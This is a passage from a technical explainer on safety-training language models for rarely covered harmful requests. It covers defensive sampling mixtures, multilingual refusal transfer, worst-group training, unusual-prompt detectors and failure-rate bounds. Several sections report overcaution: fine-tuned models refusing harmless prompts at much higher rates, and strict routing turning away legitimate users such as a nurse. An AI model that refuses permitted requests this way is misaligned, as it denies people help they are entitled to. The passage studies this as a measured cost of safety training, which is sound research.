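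The mixture helps only a little for class A. A thousand random deployment prompts contain one class A request on average, so the training set would have about two such requests and the ratio would fall to about 50. A larger e would help more, but every added prompt needs a good response.

Using a defensive mixture to sample rare events has a different drawback. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) points out that as the safe share approaches 1, the method turns back into plain sampling and loses the benefit of a good sampler. For samplers learned from data, *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) derives a bound that includes the terms a/e and e/(1 − e), where e is the safe share and a grows with the error in the learned sampler. If a is 0.01, the two terms add up to 1.01 at e = 0.01, 0.21 at e = 0.1 and 1.02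 at e = 0.5, so a moderate share is best.

The relative density ratio has the same formula as the ratio for a defensive mixture, but it changes the quantity estimated instead of the data. With a share of 0.01, both give class A a weight of about 50. The defensive mixture contains about twice as many class A examples as the old source, so the weighted share of class A is 0.001, as in deployment. The relative ratio is applied to data from the old source, so the weighted share is only 0.0005.

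### Does safety training protect what it leaves out?

Nobody can collect a thousand examples of every dangerous request in every language, so it matters how far the training carries over. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested this across languages. They took 2,000 harmful English prompts and replaced the harmful words with labelled slots, such as one for an illicit substance. They then had a model translate the templates into 43 other languages and fill the slots again. This avoids refusals, since a well-behaved model often won't translate a harmful request.

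After supervised fine-tuning and DPO on these data, they tested three models with translations of HarmBench, including ones in 16 languages that were not in the training set. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful response.

| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Other languages, before | Other languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
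| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

The protection carried over almost completely on average, but some of the 16 languages are easy cases. Bosnian, Catalan and Galician have close relatives in the training set. Hausa has none, and Apertus's rate in Hausa fell only from 11.1% to 6.9%. Including a language in the training set didn't guarantee an improvement either. Amharic was included, but Olmo's rate in it rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Perhaps the original model wrote Amharic too badly to be harmful and training made its answers more usable, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

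Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started from Llama models with refusals deliberately disabled. They trained some copies on 2,889 English preference pairs and others on the same number of pairs in each of 12 European languages. Averaged over the 12 languages, the 70-billion-parameter model's harmful response rate fell from 68% to 5.1% with English data alone and to 0.5% with all 12 languages. The difference was largest in Slovenian, where the rate was 19.8% with English alone and 1.5% with all 12. But the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better with English alone (2.5% against 3.5%).

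They conclude that English data are not enough. But English data produced most of the improvement in the larger model, and because the multilingual set was 12 times as large, some of the remaining gain may come from having more examples. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) agrees that safety data in widely used languages don't reliably protect other languages unless the developer adds some examples in them.

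Safety training on one type of harm can also make a model safer on others. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples of a single type, either harassment or illegal acts. They removed any harassment example that also involved weapons, and any illegal-acts example that also involved misinformation. The tuned models were significantly safer than the original on HarmBench as a whole and on the types of harm that the researchers had filtered out. The written principles behind the training responses that gave the safest model with broad data were not always the best with narrow data, so a developer who chooses principles by testing on familiar harms may pick the wrong ones.

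Finished models still score much higher in some safety categories than in others. In *aiXamine* (2026), xAI's Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories of a public test and below 70 in three others. The paper compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns the risks in its training data but not new ones. That may be right, but only someone with the developer's training data can check whether the weak categories were the poorly covered ones.

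*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* does have the training data. After standard DPO, models responded harmfully to 29.7% of benchmark prompts in the thinly covered categories and to 16.5% of the others. The researchers then sorted the same pairs from easy to hard, trained in three stages and updated the reference model after each stage. The rates fell to 7.5% and 4.4%. Harmful responses were still 1.7 times as frequent in the thinly covered categories as in the others, compared with 1.8 times before, so the method lowered both rates but did little to close the relative gap. Some of that gap may exist because the thinly covered categories are harder.

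### The cost in refused harmless requests

Extra safety data can make a model refuse too much. In Neuwinger and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning raised Olmo's refusal rate on non-English harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from 2.7% to 28.4%, and DPO lowered it only to 19.8%. For Llama, the same two steps raised the rate from 4.5% to 14.1% and then lowered it to 5.3%. These figures probably overstate the problem, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Llama's score on grade-school mathematics also fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, and the researchers suggest that the general instruction data they mixed in may be the cause.

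A training set that contains only harmful requests is especially risky because the model may learn to refuse harmless ones too. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models trained without harmless examples refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests. Adding harmless examples made excessive refusals much less common but raised the attack success rate from 1.3%–2.0% to 4.0%–7.3%. Excessive refusal could also explain one of the best results for unseen languages. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a Llama model tuned on Krasnodębska and colleagues' data and found almost no harmful responses on MultiJail, although eight of the nine non-English languages were absent from those data. The preferred response in that data set is always a refusal, so the model may refuse too readily.

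The wording of refusals also affects how often a model answers harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned models on harmful requests paired with either a bare refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", or an explanation of the danger with no refusal phrase. With 256 such examples, a Llama model trained on bare refusals answered 48% of harmless XSTest prompts, while one trained on explanations answered 71%. Kim and Kim report the same trend with larger safety sets. Training on explanations was slightly less safe in places. On one harmful benchmark, the model trained on explanations complied with 6% of the requests, compared with 2% for the model trained on bare refusals.

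A developer who adds a thousand class A requests should therefore write responses that explain the danger, and also add similar but harmless questions with proper answers. That could easily double the amount of writing.

### Training for the worst group

Another option is to change the objective so that a small class counts as much as a large one. Worst-group training divides the data into groups and chooses the model that minimises

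the largest, over all groups, of the average loss within the group

The groups' shares don't appear in this objective, so the developer needs no density ratio. Suppose the average loss is 2.0 on class A and 0.5 on everything else. Ordinary training minimizes the overall loss, which is about 0.5 because class A is rare, and improving on class A would barely lower it. Worst-group training minimizes the highest group loss, so it reduces the loss on class A until another group's is higher.

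*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) found that this often fails in large networks. One of its data sets has 4,795 photographs of birds, only 56 of which show waterbirds against a land background. In another, the task is to identify celebrities' hair colour, and few of the blond celebrities are men. In the third, BERT judges whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue. The table gives the accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

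| Data set | Ordinary training, full length | Worst-group training, full length | Ordinary training, stopped early | Worst-group training, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Celebrities | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With full-length training, the networks fitted almost every training example, including those in the smallest group. Every group's loss was then close to zero, so the new objective had almost nothing left to improve. Importance weights lose their effect in Byrd and Lipton's networks for much the same reason. Stopping early prevents such a close fit, so the objective can affect which groups the model gets right. It also lowered average accuracy by one to three percentage points. A strong L2 penalty worked about as well on the images, but it didn't help BERT.

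Chat models may be less likely to fit their training data perfectly, because developers often train them only briefly. Neuwinger and colleagues, for example, made a single pass through their supervised data. BERT's improvement suggests that the method could also work for language, but choosing among three labels is much simpler than writing a safe response.

Class A is also far smaller than the groups in these tests. It has one example, while the smallest group of sentence pairs has 1,521. The objective could therefore depend almost entirely on whether the model fits that example, and a wrong label would badly distort training. Sagawa and colleagues propose adding a margin of C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. This margin is about 32 times larger for one example than for a thousand, so it would concentrate training even more on the single example without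 adding information about the class.

The chi-squared penalty used in preference tuning adds similar caution for poorly covered responses, but not for poorly covered prompts.

### Sending unusual prompts elsewhere

A developer can also leave the model as it is and keep it from answering prompts that the training data don't cover. A detector scores how unusual each prompt is, using a measure such as its distance from the nearest training examples or a classifier's estimate of the density ratio. Prompts that score above a threshold go to a stricter policy or to a person. The stricter policy might be a fixed refusal or a second model with tighter rules, though a second model trained on the same prompts may fail on the same unusual ones.

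A detector needs a much less accurate estimate of the ratio than weighting does. In the earlier example of two well-separated bell curves, the true ratio was about 3,000 and a badly fitted classifier estimated it at 485 million. That estimate would be useless as a weight, but both numbers are above a threshold of 100, so the detector would make the right decision.

The detector's threshold determines how many ordinary prompts it flags (false alarms) and how many of the prompts it is meant to catch get through (misses). The classifier in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* separated benchmark prompts from training prompts with scores of 0.964 to 0.998. If its outputs for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, those scores would correspond to the following error rates.

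| Separation score | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.964 | 1% | 41% |
| 0.964 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.998 | 1% | 4% |
| 0.998 | 0.1% | 16% |

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is expensive for a service that handles ten million prompts a day. Of those prompts, 10,000 belong to class A. The weaker detector would flag about 5,900 of these and miss 4,100. It would also flag about 100,000 other prompts, so only one flagged prompt in 18 would be from class A. If a person needed a minute to review each flagged prompt, the service would need about 220 full-time reviewers. A stricter automatic policy would cost far less, but it could turn away a nurse with an urgent question about an overdose.

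These error rates are probably optimistic for class A. The classifier learned from examples of both groups and could use differences in style, whereas a detector for unknown regions can learn only from the training prompts. Such a detector also measures how unusual a prompt is rather than how dangerous it is, so it may flag a question about a phone released last month and miss a dangerous request that reads like ordinary chemistry. Anthropic's routing of risky requests avoids this problem by looking for dangerous topics, but someone has to choose those topics.

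### Reporting bounds

If the source has no examples from a region, a developer can still report a range for the failure rate there. Statisticians call this partial identification, because the data and the stated assumptions narrow down the failure rate but don't determine it exactly. Chen and colleagues argue that a range is the correct result in an unsupported region and that reporting a single number is a mistake.

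With no assumptions, the failure rate in the region could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow the range by assuming smoothness. They study how to predict the results of a new decision rule from records of an old one, but the same reasoning applies to prompts. Suppose the failure rate can change by at most L for each unit of distance between prompts. For an uncovered prompt x at distance d from a covered prompt z,

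failure rate at z − L × d ≤ failure rate at x ≤ failure rate at z + L × d

For example, if the rate is 2% at z, L is 0.1 and d is 3, the rate at x is at most 32%. The developer calculates these limits from every covered prompt and keeps the tightest.

The choice of L heavily affects the result. Khan and colleagues tested the method on a biological data set with eight features, each between 0 and 1. With L = 1, the range contained the true value 41% of the time for samples of 1,000 and almost never for samples of 2,000 or more. In the larger samples, the fitted outcomes usually changed faster than L allowed, so the method gave no range. With L = 5 and 10,000 examples, the range contained the true value 98% of the time. But L = 5 lets the outcome go from 0 to 1 when a single feature changes by 0.2, so it rules out very little.

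The failure at L = 1 is useful because it shows that L is too small. However, only data from covered regions can show this. If a model refuses every covered request but complies when the request is in an uncovered format, the failure rate jumps where there are no data to reveal it.

Prompts are also difficult because their embeddings have so many dimensions. Khan and colleagues prove that, with n examples in k dimensions, the worst-case squared error in estimating the limits shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(k + 2)). With 100,000 examples, that factor is about 0.06 in six dimensions but 0.96 in 500, where 100,000 examples are hardly better than one. A developer would first have to reduce the embeddings to a few numbers and then argue that the failure rate varies smoothly with those numbers.

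### Regions that nobody has thought of

Collecting examples and worst-group training both require the developer to name the region in advance. Some versions of worst-case training don't need named groups and instead prepare the model for every distribution close to the training distribution. Sagawa and colleagues warn that this can make the model too pessimistic by preparing it for implausible cases. If "close" means a limit on the density ratio or the KL divergence, these versions also can't cover an unsupported region, because they only reweight examples the developer already has.

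A defensive mixture works for unforeseen regions if they are common enough. Ten thousand random deployment prompts would include about ten from a class the size of class A, and whoever writes the responses doesn't need to know that the class exists. But for something as rare as the flagged biology chats, at about 9 per million, the same sample would have only a 9% chance of including one.

An unusual-input detector can catch an unforeseen request the first time anyone sends it, if the request looks unusual. Bounds can also cover an unforeseen region, but they don't change how the model responds, and they are too wide to be useful without a defensible smoothness assumption. Existing safety training can carry over to a region that nobody foresaw, but the Hausa and Slovenian examples show that this carry-over can be weak where the developer has no tests.

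Developers can also use the first two methods to discover poorly covered regions. If reviewers group the flagged and randomly sampled prompts by subject and form, they may notice a kind of request that the training set lacks. Developers can then use the methods for estimating rare failures to see how badly the model handles such requests, and start collecting examples.
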